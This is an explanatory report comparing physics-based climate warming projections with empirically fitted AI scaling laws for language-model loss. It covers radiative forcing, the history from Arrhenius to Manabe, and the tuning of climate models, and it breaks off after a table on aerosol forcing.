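# Physics-based warming projections and empirical AI scaling laws: how much a forecast depends on knowing the mechanism

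## What is being compared?

Climate scientists forecast how much Earth will warm as carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and AI developers forecast how well a large model will perform before they train it. Both groups make claims about conditions nobody has yet observed. The climate forecast rests mainly on the physics of how the atmosphere absorbs and emits radiation, which physicists worked out before anyone had measured the warming. AI developers instead rely on curves that researchers fit to earlier, smaller models, and no agreed theory explains the shape of those curves. This report compares the two to examine how much a forecast's reliability depends on knowing the mechanism behind it.

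An example of a physics-based forecast comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. Carbon dioxide is now at roughly one and a half times its pre-industrial level, so the estimate can't yet be checked against an actual doubling.

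The AI forecast comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Its researchers fitted a curve to a series of small models and used it to register in advance a forecast of a much larger model's final "loss" (roughly, the average prediction error). Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the result and took 300 times less computing than the large run. That run was the biggest in its series, at 10²³ arithmetic operations, but far from the biggest in the world. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put most of the company's 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

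### Training runs, compute and loss

A language model is a very long formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The formula's adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, start out random. At each step of training, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. A *training run* is the whole sequence of steps. Marin's large run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens in 74,883 steps, or about 8.4 million tokens a step.

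In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the ingredients of deep learning as a network design, a dataset, a measure of success and a rule for updating the parameters. They point out that an experimenter can record every number involved. Theorists struggle because the ingredients interact in complex ways.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the run above, 6 × 25 billion × 628 billion comes to 9.4 × 10²², or about 10²³. A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more.

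*Loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Each token's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss is the average of these scores. Certainty in the right token scores 0, and a probability of one in ten scores 2.3. A model that guessed evenly among the 128,256 tokens in Marin's vocabulary would score 11.8. The project registered a forecast of 2.252 for another run of 10²³ operations, with a different design, and the run finished with a lower (better) loss, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. A model would score 2.252 if it always gave the right token one chance in 9.5. That 9.5 is the *perplexity*, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats as equivalent to loss, since either can be computed from the other.

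Loss has two limitations that matter later. First, it depends on the text used for the test. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. GPT-4 scores about 0.91 on that sample, according to a company figure reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and comparing this score with Marin's 2.252 would be meaningless. Second, loss describes only the model produced by the first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises solving problems and behaving as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss leaves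 out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

### Power laws

The central empirical finding, in the summary of Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, is that loss falls predictably as a power law when developers increase model size, data or compute. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for this relation. With compute as the variable, a simple version is

L = E + A/C^α

E is the *irreducible loss*, the part that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is partly unpredictable. The *coefficient* A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and the *exponent* α sets how fast it falls. The table uses the invented values E = 1.70, A = 100 and α = 0.1.

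| Compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | log₁₀ of compute | log₁₀ of loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 2.70 | 20 | 0.0 |
| 10²¹ | 0.79 | 2.49 | 21 | −0.1 |
| 10²² | 0.63 | 2.33 | 22 | −0.2 |
| 10²³ | 0.50 | 2.20 | 23 | −0.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.40 | 2.10 | 24 | −0.4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.79, so the absolute gains shrink (0.21, then 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10). The last two columns show why this loss plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so log(A/C^α) equals log A − α log C, which is a straight line with slope −α when plotted against log C. The total loss includes the floor, so its curve flattens as it nears E.

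When the exponent is small, reducing the loss takes far more compute. By Zhao and Ren's formula, halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/α) times the resources, which for α = 0.1 is about a thousand times the compute. The table also puts Marin's error of 0.2% in context. Any forecast looks good when its error is given as a percentage of total loss, since in this example even ten times the compute lowers the total by only about 5%. An error of 0.2% is still small compared with that 5%.

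### Forcing, feedback and sensitivity

*Global mean temperature* is the average temperature near the surface across the whole planet, land and sea, usually over a year or more. Climate scientists mostly quote it as a difference from its late nineteenth-century average.

Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating heat to space. *Radiative forcing* is how much an outside factor, such as added carbon dioxide, changes this balance, measured in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space, so the planet warms until it again loses as much energy as it gains.

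A *feedback* is a response to warming that itself changes the energy balance. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which adds to the warming. Other feedbacks reduce it, and clouds can do either, depending on their height and thickness.

*Climate sensitivity* combines forcing and feedbacks in one number. *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Somerville, 2025) defines the 3°C figure as the warming expected at equilibrium from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The climate reaches equilibrium only after the ocean has finished warming, which takes centuries. The *transient climate response* is the smaller warming reached when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled, while the ocean is still warming.

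### Both forecasts begin with "if"

The 3°C figure is the warming expected if carbon dioxide doubles, with no date attached. Forecasting the temperature in 2100 also requires assuming a path of emissions, so the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gives results for five illustrative scenarios. Climate scientists call such a conditional forecast a projection. A fair test of a projection has to separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the calculated response.

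A scaling law is conditional in the same way. It predicts the loss for a given amount of compute or data, but not whether anyone will buy the chips needed. It also assumes that the training recipe stays much the same. Unlike climate scientists, who can't choose the world's emissions, developers can choose these conditions. Marin could fix the size of its run in advance, which makes for a clean test of the scaling law.

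A plot of loss against calendar date combines the effects of everything that changed over that time. Using OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. That error would not by itself have refuted a scaling law, because the date is not one of the law's variables. More compute, better data or a better training recipe could each have steepened the trend.

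### From Moore's law to Newton

A *first-principles forecast* takes its form and main constants from established laws and independent measurements, not from past values of the quantity it forecasts. An *empirical forecast* fits a curve to those past values and extends it. Either may involve *extrapolation*, which means using a relation outside the range of conditions in which it was measured. Most real forecasts fall somewhere between purely first-principles and purely empirical.

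Moore's law is at the empirical end. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and he projected that the trend would continue for another decade. No law of physics sets that rate. In 1975 Moore revised it to a doubling every two years.

Kepler's laws of planetary motion are empirical too. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler fitted a power law to the six planets then known and found that a planet's period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun. He had no theory of gravity to derive it from. Yet when William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, about 19 times as far from the Sun as Earth and twice as far as Saturn, the formula gave the right period of 84 years. So a forecast's place on this range describes where the forecast comes from, not how reliable it is.

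Tide tables fall between the two because they use both known physics and past measurements. The motions of the Moon and Sun set the periods of the tidal cycles, such as the main lunar cycle of 12.42 hours. The height and timing of each cycle at a given harbour depend on the coastline and the sea floor, and the makers of the tables fit these to past readings from that harbour's gauge.

Newton's theory of gravitation is at the first-principles end. An astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit from the Sun's mass and the planet's present position and velocity, without any record of its past motion.

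Climate projections belong between the tide tables and Newton. They are based mainly on radiation physics, but climate models also contain *parameterisations*, which are simplified and partly fitted formulas for processes too small for the models to resolve, such as cloud formation. Scaling laws belong near Kepler and Moore, but it is much harder to say which of the two they resemble more. Simon and colleagues think they are closer to Kepler's laws, and note that the laws of Boyle, Hooke and Ohm also began as regularities in data and were explained only later. These precedents are encouraging, but they include only regularities that lasted.

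### What understanding can supply

"Understanding the mechanism" can mean knowing the form of the curve, its constants, or the conditions under which it stops holding. A forecaster may know one without the others. The makers of tide tables, for example, know the form but have to fit the constants to data.

The form matters because different curves can agree closely where there are data and diverge beyond them. Suppose someone fitted a pure power law, which has no floor, to only the table's total losses at 10²⁰ and 10²² operations. At 10²¹ that curve would be off by 0.6%, which ordinary noise could hide. By 10²⁶ it would give a loss of 1.74 where the true formula gives 1.95, and further out it would drop below the floor. A theory that established whether a floor exists would settle the choice between the two forms before anyone paid for the larger run.

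Newton showed that an inverse-square force makes Kepler's exponent exactly 3/2 and that the mass of the central body sets the coefficient. Jupiter's moons therefore share the planets' exponent but have a different coefficient. Physicists call it *universality* when systems that differ in detail share the same exponents. For carbon dioxide, the constants behind the forcing come from laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared light. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for language models. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can robustly predict the observed exponents in advance from the data and the network's design across realistic settings.

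The limits of a relation are often the last thing we learn from a theory. Kepler's laws are exact only for a planet pulled by the Sun alone, and Newton's equations let us calculate how far Jupiter and Saturn pull each other off the orbits those laws predict. Newton's theory also has limits. Astronomers had measured a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity accounted for it in 1915. Researchers know some of the things that can break a scaling law. Zhao and Ren restrict an exponent to the family of models and the range that someone has measured, because new data or a new training method can change both the slope and the floor. Even with the same training recipe, a good fit over that range does not show how far beyond it the line stays straight.

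## How does physics give a figure for warming?

### The energy budget

Space is a vacuum, so Earth can lose heat to it only as radiation. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun directly. A sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, so the average over the whole planet, night side included, is a quarter of that, or 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and the ground reflect about 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre.

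The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a warm body radiates:

F = σT⁴

Here F is in watts per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero, with 0°C at 273 K), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A planet that radiates 238 watts per square metre must have a temperature of (238/σ)^¼ = 255 K, or −18°C. A colder planet would radiate less than it absorbed and warm up, and a hotter one would cool.

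The ground is much warmer than 255 K. It averages about 288 K (15°C), and at that temperature it radiates 390 watts per square metre. The two temperatures are consistent because most of the ground's radiation never reaches space. The 255 K figure is an average over the places from which heat does escape to space, most of which are in the atmosphere.

### Why added carbon dioxide warms the ground

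Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let infrared radiation through. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb and emit it at particular wavelengths, and they emit less when the air is colder. At the wavelengths they absorb strongly, these gases take up radiation from the ground before it travels far. The air then emits radiation of its own, and the layer above absorbs most of that. Radiation at these wavelengths escapes to space only from heights where little absorbing gas remains above.

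In the *troposphere*, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, air cools by about 6.5°C with each kilometre of height. The ground is 33°C warmer than the temperature at which the planet radiates, 255 K, so heat escapes to space from an average height of about 5 kilometres.

Adding carbon dioxide puts more absorbing gas above that height, so radiation escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and emits less. *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine, 2024) defines carbon dioxide's radiative forcing as the size of this drop in emission with surface and air temperatures held fixed.

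Earth then warms until the new, higher emission level reaches 255 K. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, explain that the ground warms too because the emission level returns to its old temperature at a greater height. Air gets warmer towards the ground, so a longer distance down means a warmer surface. If the level rises by 150 metres, the air there is about 1°C colder, which cuts the emission by about 3.7 watts per square metre. Once the balance is restored, the ground is about 1°C warmer.

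### Why each doubling counts the same

A single emission height gives only the direction of the effect. To find how the forcing depends on the amount of carbon dioxide, we need the gas's absorption spectrum. Most of carbon dioxide's greenhouse effect comes from a band of wavelengths around 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), or a frequency of 20 terahertz. Absorption varies so much across this band that, according to *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm of Its Concentration* (Romps, Seeley and Edman, 2022), one metre of surface air is virtually opaque at the centre, while the whole depth of a dry atmosphere is virtually transparent at the edges.

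Between those extremes the absorption falls off roughly exponentially. At a distance d from the central frequency, its strength is

k = k₀ e^(−d/w)

where k₀ is the strength at the centre and w sets how fast it falls. Wordsworth and colleagues put w at about 0.37 terahertz, so absorption drops tenfold for every 0.85 terahertz. The atmosphere's *optical depth* at a given frequency is the absorption strength multiplied by the amount of gas, C·k·m, where C is the concentration and m is a constant for the air column. Where the optical depth is well above 1, almost nothing from the ground gets through. Where it is well below 1, almost everything does. The edge of the opaque region is where it equals 1:

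C·k₀·m·e^(−d/w) = 1, so d = w ln(C·k₀·m)

Doubling C adds w ln 2 to d, whatever the initial value of C. The opaque region therefore widens by 0.26 terahertz on each side of the centre, or 0.51 in all. In effect, emission from the cold *stratosphere*, the layer above the troposphere, replaces emission from the warm ground across that added width.

Romps and colleagues compare carbon dioxide's absorption band to a freight train climbing from the ground to the stratosphere, with an equal share of the band's frequencies in each car. Each doubling of carbon dioxide moves the train forward by one car length, which has the same net effect as moving one car from the ground to the stratosphere.

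The Planck formula, which gives a warm body's emission at each frequency, converts this into watts. Near 20 terahertz, ground at 288 K emits about 13.7 watts per square metre for every terahertz, and a stratosphere at 217 K emits about 4.5. Replacing the ground's emission with the stratosphere's over 0.51 terahertz cuts the total by about 4.7 watts per square metre under a clear, dry sky. The global average is lower because clouds and water vapour already block some of the ground's radiation.

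Detailed calculations, which add up the effect of the individual absorption lines in laboratory tables, give the standard formula:

ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀)

Here ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre, C₀ the starting concentration and C the new one. Wordsworth and colleagues quote an accuracy of about 10% for the coefficient 5.35. A doubling gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.7 watts per square metre, and a second doubling gives another 3.7. The rise so far, to about one and a half times the pre-industrial level, gives 2.2, nearly 60% of the forcing from a doubling. The IPCC's 2021 assessment uses a slightly higher value of 3.9 for a doubling because it includes adjustments in the air and clouds that occur before the surface warms.

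### What the explanation adds to the calculation

Scientists had this number long before they agreed on a simple reason for the logarithm. The single emission height suggests a simple explanation. Air thins exponentially with height, so each doubling of carbon dioxide raises the emission level by the same distance, and in the troposphere the temperature falls by the same amount over that distance. If this were the reason, the forcing from any evenly mixed greenhouse gas would grow logarithmically with its concentration and be proportional to how steeply the air cools with height.

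Romps and colleagues tested this account against a model that computes the radiation at each frequency separately. They found that the logarithm comes from the shape of carbon dioxide's absorption band, and that steady cooling with height is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The disagreement did not harm the forecast for carbon dioxide, because the detailed calculations use measured absorption and don't require an explanation of the result. The disagreement does matter for other gases. Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus (2025), in *Analytical Models of Instantaneous Radiative Forcing across Opacity Regimes*, show that a gas too scarce to make the air opaque at any frequency has a forcing proportional to its concentration, not to the logarithm of its concentration. Chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, behave this way, as would carbon dioxide if the air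 held only a few parts per billion of it. Methane and nitrous oxide fall between the proportional and logarithmic cases.

For carbon dioxide itself, Romps and colleagues find that the logarithm is a good approximation from 4 to 4,096 parts per million. Before industrialization, the air held about 280 parts per million. The theory therefore gives both the curve and the range over which it holds, and that range includes any concentration people are likely to produce.

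The formula also explains an exception that could not be derived from a curve fitted to global averages. The forcing depends on the ground being warmer than the stratosphere, but on the Antarctic Plateau the ground is occasionally colder. When it is, as Czarnecki and colleagues point out, the formula correctly gives a negative immediate forcing, meaning that extra carbon dioxide increases the heat lost to space.

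*A Net Flux-Weighted Analytical Generalization of the Greenhouse Effect* (2026) derives the logarithm from the exponential edges of the band but leaves its multiplier as an empirical constant. Wordsworth and colleagues explain the constants by deriving the band from the masses of the carbon dioxide molecule's atoms, the length and stiffness of its bonds, and quantum mechanics. The molecule can bend, at a frequency of 20.0 terahertz, or stretch symmetrically, at 40.1 terahertz. The second frequency is almost exactly twice the first, apparently by coincidence, so the two motions interact in what physicists call a Fermi resonance. This produces extra absorption on both sides of the central peak, which widens the band and accounts for much of carbon dioxide's strength as a greenhouse gas.

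Some of the inputs, such as bond stiffness, still come from measurements of a molecule, but none comes from a record of Earth's temperature.

### From watts to degrees

The last step is to find how much warming cancels a given forcing. The *Planck response* is the extra heat that Earth radiates for each degree of warming if nothing else changes. A first estimate comes from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. The slope of σT⁴ is 4σT³, which is 3.8 watts per square metre per degree at 255 K. Calculations that allow for the different emission heights at different wavelengths give about 3.2. Dividing the forcing from doubled CO₂, 3.7 watts per square metre, by 3.2 gives 1.2°C of warming.

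Other things do change, of course. The air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. Snow and ice melt, and the darker surface beneath absorbs more sunlight. Each of these feedbacks reduces the net amount of heat that Earth sheds per degree of warming. If λ is that net amount, then

ΔT = ΔF/λ

The table adds the feedbacks one at a time, using the central estimates in the IPCC's 2021 assessment and its forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre.

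| Responses included | λ (W/m² per °C) | Warming from a doubling (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Planck response only | 3.22 | 1.2 |
| + water vapour and the change in how air cools with height | 1.92 | 2.0 |
| + snow and ice | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| + clouds | 1.15 | 3.4 |

Whatever the order of the rows, a given reduction in λ adds more warming when λ is already small. Snow and ice take 0.35 off λ and add 0.5°C. Clouds, the least certain entry, take off only slightly more, 0.42, but add 0.9°C. For the same reason, a modest error in one feedback can become a large error in the warming. The IPCC's overall best estimate is 3°C rather than 3.4°C because it also draws on evidence from the warming so far and from ancient climates.

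Our confidence in the physics falls with each step of the calculation. The forcing follows from radiation laws and laboratory spectra to within about 10%, and the 1.2°C follows almost as directly. Getting from 1.2°C to 3°C depends on how water, ice and clouds behave in a warmer world, and the theory of that behavior is much less complete.

### Arrhenius's calculation of 1896

The Swedish physicist and chemist Svante Arrhenius worked through this chain by hand before anyone had a good spectrum of carbon dioxide. He wanted to explain the ice ages. His *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896) calculated how much the temperature would change if the gas, then called carbonic acid, became scarcer or more plentiful.

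Arrhenius needed to know how strongly the air absorbs infrared, but he could not afford the apparatus to measure it, so he used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's observations of moonlight. Langley had recorded infrared radiation from the Moon to work out its temperature, using a rock-salt prism to split the radiation into 21 groups of rays. When the Moon is low, its rays cross more air, and so more carbon dioxide, and on humid nights they cross more water vapour. Arrhenius compared 24 series of readings to estimate how much each gas absorbed in each group.

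The data were rough, and a few of the results implied that a gas strengthened the rays passing through it. Arrhenius called this a physical absurdity and set the absorption to zero in those cases. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, notes that Langley had warned that he was not absolutely sure of any conclusion from his investigation.

Arrhenius then wrote equations for the heat passing between ground, air and space, treating the atmosphere as one layer. He solved them for each ten-degree band of latitude and each season, at five concentrations of carbon dioxide. After each first answer, he raised the water vapour so that the air still held the same share of the maximum possible at its temperature (constant *relative humidity*), and solved again. Crawford cites an estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 calculations, which took him most of 1895.

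Arrhenius found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause warming of between 4.95°C near the equator and 6.05°C in the far north. He also noticed that when carbon dioxide rises by equal ratios, temperature rises by nearly equal steps, which means that warming is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the carbon dioxide ratio. Between 60 and 70 degrees north, he calculated warming of 3.5°C for one and a half times the carbon dioxide, 6.05°C for twice and 9.3°C for three times. Dividing these figures by the natural logarithms of 1.5, 2 and 3 gives nearly constant values of 8.7, 8.7 and 8.5.

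Arrhenius had no theory of why the rule held, and he wrote that it "naturally holds good only in the part investigated". His data came from Langley's readings, which covered only a limited range of carbon dioxide, so he labelled every result above one and a half times the existing level as extrapolated, including the result for a doubling.

His figure is close to the modern one partly by luck. Archer and Pierrehumbert identify two large errors that pulled in opposite directions:

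- **The absorption data.** Langley's measurements did not reach the 15-micron band, where carbon dioxide matters most. Arrhenius thought they went well past it, because he had worked out the longer wavelengths by extending a straight line beyond the angles at which anyone had calibrated such a prism. The true relation bends, as the French climate scientist Jean-Louis Dufresne showed in 2009. The faulty absorption values made the warming too large.
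- **The single layer.** A one-layer atmosphere has no high, cold, dry air, which is where added carbon dioxide has most effect. This made the warming too small.

Arrhenius's one-layer model gives only about 1°C of warming for a doubling of CO2 when it uses a correct spectrum, even with the water vapour feedback. A modern many-layered model using his spectrum would give a figure far above the IPCC's range. His 5 to 6°C is therefore poor evidence that physicists had already settled the number in 1896. Later scientists kept his method of balancing the heat, including the water vapour, and solving for temperature. They could correct his inputs one by one because each stood for something they could measure separately.

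### Were the absorption bands already full?

In 1900 Knut Ångström, a physicist at Uppsala, argued that adding carbon dioxide can make no difference because the gas already absorbs all the infrared it can at its own wavelengths. He also claimed that water vapour absorbs so strongly that carbon dioxide would have little effect in any case. Archer and Pierrehumbert think his paper may have kept most atmospheric scientists from taking Arrhenius seriously for nearly half a century.

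Ångström was right that absorption by carbon dioxide can saturate, and it has done so at the centre of the band. At the pre-industrial concentration, the saturated part runs from about 13.5 to 17 microns. Absorption is weaker outside that range, so extra gas can still absorb more radiation there. Ångström's laboratory measurements were too inaccurate to show this. Even on Venus, which has 300,000 times as much carbon dioxide as Earth, absorption isn't saturated at every wavelength.

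His argument would fail even if the whole band were saturated at ground level. It relies on how much radiation gets through the atmosphere from bottom to top, but warming depends on the temperature of the air from which radiation leaves. Air gets thinner, colder and drier with height, so above some level it is no longer opaque. More carbon dioxide moves that level up, into colder air. The point about water vapour fails for the same reason, since most of the vapour lies low in the atmosphere.

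Archer and Pierrehumbert remark that anyone could have given this answer with the physics of Arrhenius's day. Scientists agreed on the laws of radiation, but for decades they applied them to the wrong quantity.

### Manabe and Wetherald's column of air

A related mistake lasted longer than Ångström's. Several researchers in the mid-twentieth century had good absorption data but tried to calculate the warming from the heat budget of the ground alone, assuming that rising air would carry away as much heat as before. By 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller was getting answers that varied greatly with small changes in his assumptions. According to Mitchell, in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, Möller concluded that the carbon dioxide theory of climate change had become "very questionable".

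The ground can't warm much without the air above it warming too. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, explain that each degree by which the ground gets hotter than the air touching it increases the heat flow between them about ten times as much as a degree of warming in both increases the heat lost to space. The ground and troposphere therefore warm roughly together, and the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere sets their temperature.

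Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory, built this into a computer model in 1967. It represented the whole planet by a single average column of air, divided into layers. The program went through the following steps:

1. Calculate the radiation that each layer absorbs and emits, from laboratory data on water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone.
2. Warm or cool each layer accordingly.
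3. Wherever the temperature now falls by more than 6.5°C per kilometre, mix heat upward until it falls by exactly that much. This is the *convective adjustment*, and it stands in for all the rising air and storms of the real troposphere.
4. Reset the water vapour to match the new temperatures, and repeat until the heat leaving the top equals the sunlight absorbed.

Manabe and Wetherald ran the model to equilibrium, doubled the carbon dioxide and ran it again. When they kept the absolute amount of water vapour fixed, the surface warmed by about 1.3°C, close to the 1.2°C that the Planck response gives. When they instead fixed the relative humidity, so that warmer air held more vapour, the water vapour feedback nearly doubled the warming, to 2.36°C.

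Two of the model's inputs were based on observations rather than laws of physics. The 6.5°C per kilometre is roughly the average in the real troposphere. Fixed relative humidity is an assumption, which Manabe and Wetherald supported by noting that relative humidity changes little between summer and winter, although the temperature changes a lot. They assumed this would also hold in a warmer climate. Jeevanjee and colleagues recount that the assumption has since held up in several generations of three-dimensional models, in observed trends in the tropics and in the response to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which briefly cooled the planet.

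Errors cancelled here too, though to a lesser extent than in 1896. With a cloudless sky, the model gave a warming of close to 3°C, which is today's central estimate. But it left out the feedbacks from clouds and from melting snow and ice, and Jeevanjee and colleagues note that mistakes in its radiation calculation, which Manabe corrected in 1971, made up for the omission. The near-doubling from water vapour is more reliable because it comes from comparing two runs of the same model.

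### The stratosphere cools

The same calculation gave a second result. While the ground and troposphere warmed, the stratosphere cooled.

Convection does not link the stratosphere's temperature to the ground's. The stratosphere's temperature depends mostly on a balance between the sunlight that ozone absorbs there and the infrared that carbon dioxide emits. The air is so thin that much of this infrared escapes straight to space. Extra carbon dioxide makes the air emit infrared more readily without adding to the sunlight it absorbs, so the air cools until the two balance again.

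Satellites and other instruments have since recorded the cooling of the stratosphere, and almost every later simulation of human-caused warming has reproduced it. It is a valuable test because other causes of surface warming would not have the same effect on the stratosphere. A brighter Sun, for example, would warm both. No one could have predicted the cooling by extending a graph of surface temperatures, because such a graph contains no information about the air 40 kilometres up.

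Ozone loss complicates the test. Chlorofluorocarbons destroyed part of the ozone layer during the same decades, and with less ozone to absorb sunlight, the stratosphere would have cooled anyway. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that ozone loss accounts for most of the cooling in the lower stratosphere. The evidence for carbon dioxide's effect is therefore clearest higher up.

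## How much of a climate projection is fitted, and how well have projections done?

### What the equations supply

Manabe and Wetherald modelled a column of air without winds or oceans. A modern climate model, called a *general circulation model*, divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid. It computes how air, water and heat move between neighbouring cells in short time steps, simulating a century or more.

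Much of this comes from established physics. Newton's laws, applied to fluids, give the winds and currents, and conservation of energy and mass governs the heat and water. The radiation calculation uses the same laboratory spectra as the forcing formula, but modellers simplify it to save computing time.

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical spacing of a climate model's grid as 25 to 300 kilometres. A cumulus cloud may be only a few hundred metres across, so the equations of motion can't produce it on such a grid, and modellers use a parameterisation instead. A simple one takes the average humidity and temperature of a grid cell and uses an empirical relation to estimate the fraction of the cell that cloud covers. A more elaborate one treats all the cumulus in a cell as a single plume of warm, moist air and calculates what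 happens as it rises. Even the plume calculation needs numbers, such as how fast the plume mixes with the air around it, that neither theory nor measurement determines precisely at that scale.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from | What modellers have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption and emission of radiation | Radiation laws and laboratory spectra | Little, apart from shortcuts in the calculation |
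| Large-scale winds and currents | Fluid motion and conservation laws | Little, above the size of a grid cell |
| Rising air and storms | Simplified physical picture | Mixing rates, conversion of cloud water to rain |
| Clouds | Mixture of physics and fitted relations | Cloud cover, droplet size, speed of falling ice |
| Aerosols | Emissions records, chemistry and cloud formulas | Effect of particles on cloud brightness |

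*Aerosols* are tiny airborne particles, such as the sulphates that form when people burn coal. They reflect sunlight, and they also make clouds reflect more of it, because water condenses on them and forms more, smaller droplets. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's assessment, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) estimate that aerosols had a forcing of −1.1 watts per square metre between 1750 and 2019, with a range from −1.7 to −0.4. Their estimate for carbon dioxide is 2.16, with a range from 1.90 to 2.41. The aerosol range is more than twice as wide, although the estimated forcing is only about half as large.

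Finer grids won't remove the need for parameterisations soon. According to Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026), a model that ran on the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2022 had cells about 3 kilometres wide and still could not represent low clouds directly. The climate physicist Tapio Schneider estimates that doing so would take about 100 billion times today's computing power. His group instead trained an algorithm to set the cloud parameters of a global model, using detailed simulations by Google researchers of more than 8,000 small patches of cloud. The parameters are still fitted, but to fluid dynamics simulations instead of the climate record.

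### How modellers tune a model

*Tuning* means choosing values for the uncertain parameters that bring the model's output close to selected observations. One such parameter is the speed at which ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, the high, thin ice clouds shrink, which lets more sunlight in and more heat out. Several modelling centres use the same formula for this speed and multiply it by an adjustable factor. They change the factor until the absorbed sunlight and the escaping heat are both close to the observed value of about 240 watts per square metre.

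A model needs this adjustment because small errors in its energy balance cause large errors in its temperature. Hourdin and colleagues estimate that a change of 1 watt per square metre moves a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre overall, so a 5% error in their effect would shift the temperature by that much, and satellites can't measure the effect that precisely.

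In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 reported adjusting parameters. Seventy percent of the centres named the net flow of energy at the top of the atmosphere as the decisive target, and 26% named global mean temperature. The centres most often adjusted cloud properties.

Tuning the energy balance differs from fitting a curve to past warming. It determines how much sunlight the clouds reflect today, but not how the clouds will change as the planet warms, and climate sensitivity depends on that change. Two modelling centres can tune their models to the same present-day balance and get quite different sensitivities when they double the carbon dioxide.

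### Why a match with past warming is weak evidence

Modellers often test a model with a *hindcast*, a simulation of a period that has already happened. Nearly all models reproduce the warming since the nineteenth century reasonably well, but this is less impressive because modellers already knew the observed warming when they developed them. In the survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 35% of respondents rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target in development, while 30% said they did not consider it at all. Even a group that never tunes directly to the observed warming may stop adjusting a parameter once the simulated warming looks right, or replace a cloud formula that makes it look wrong.

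A model can also get the right warming from two wrong numbers. While forcing is rising steadily, the warming is approximately

ΔT = ΔF/(λ + κ)

where λ is the extra heat that Earth sheds per degree of warming, as before, and κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree. Suppose two models agree about greenhouse gases but take opposite ends of the IPCC's range for aerosols. The figures below are invented, but λ + κ stays within the span of real models.

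| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far (W/m²) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Aerosol forcing so far (W/m²) | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Total forcing so far (W/m²) | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| λ + κ (W/m² per °C) | 1.75 | 2.83 |
| Warming so far (°C) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Warming with 6 W/m² from greenhouse gases and no aerosols (°C) | 3.4 | 2.1 |

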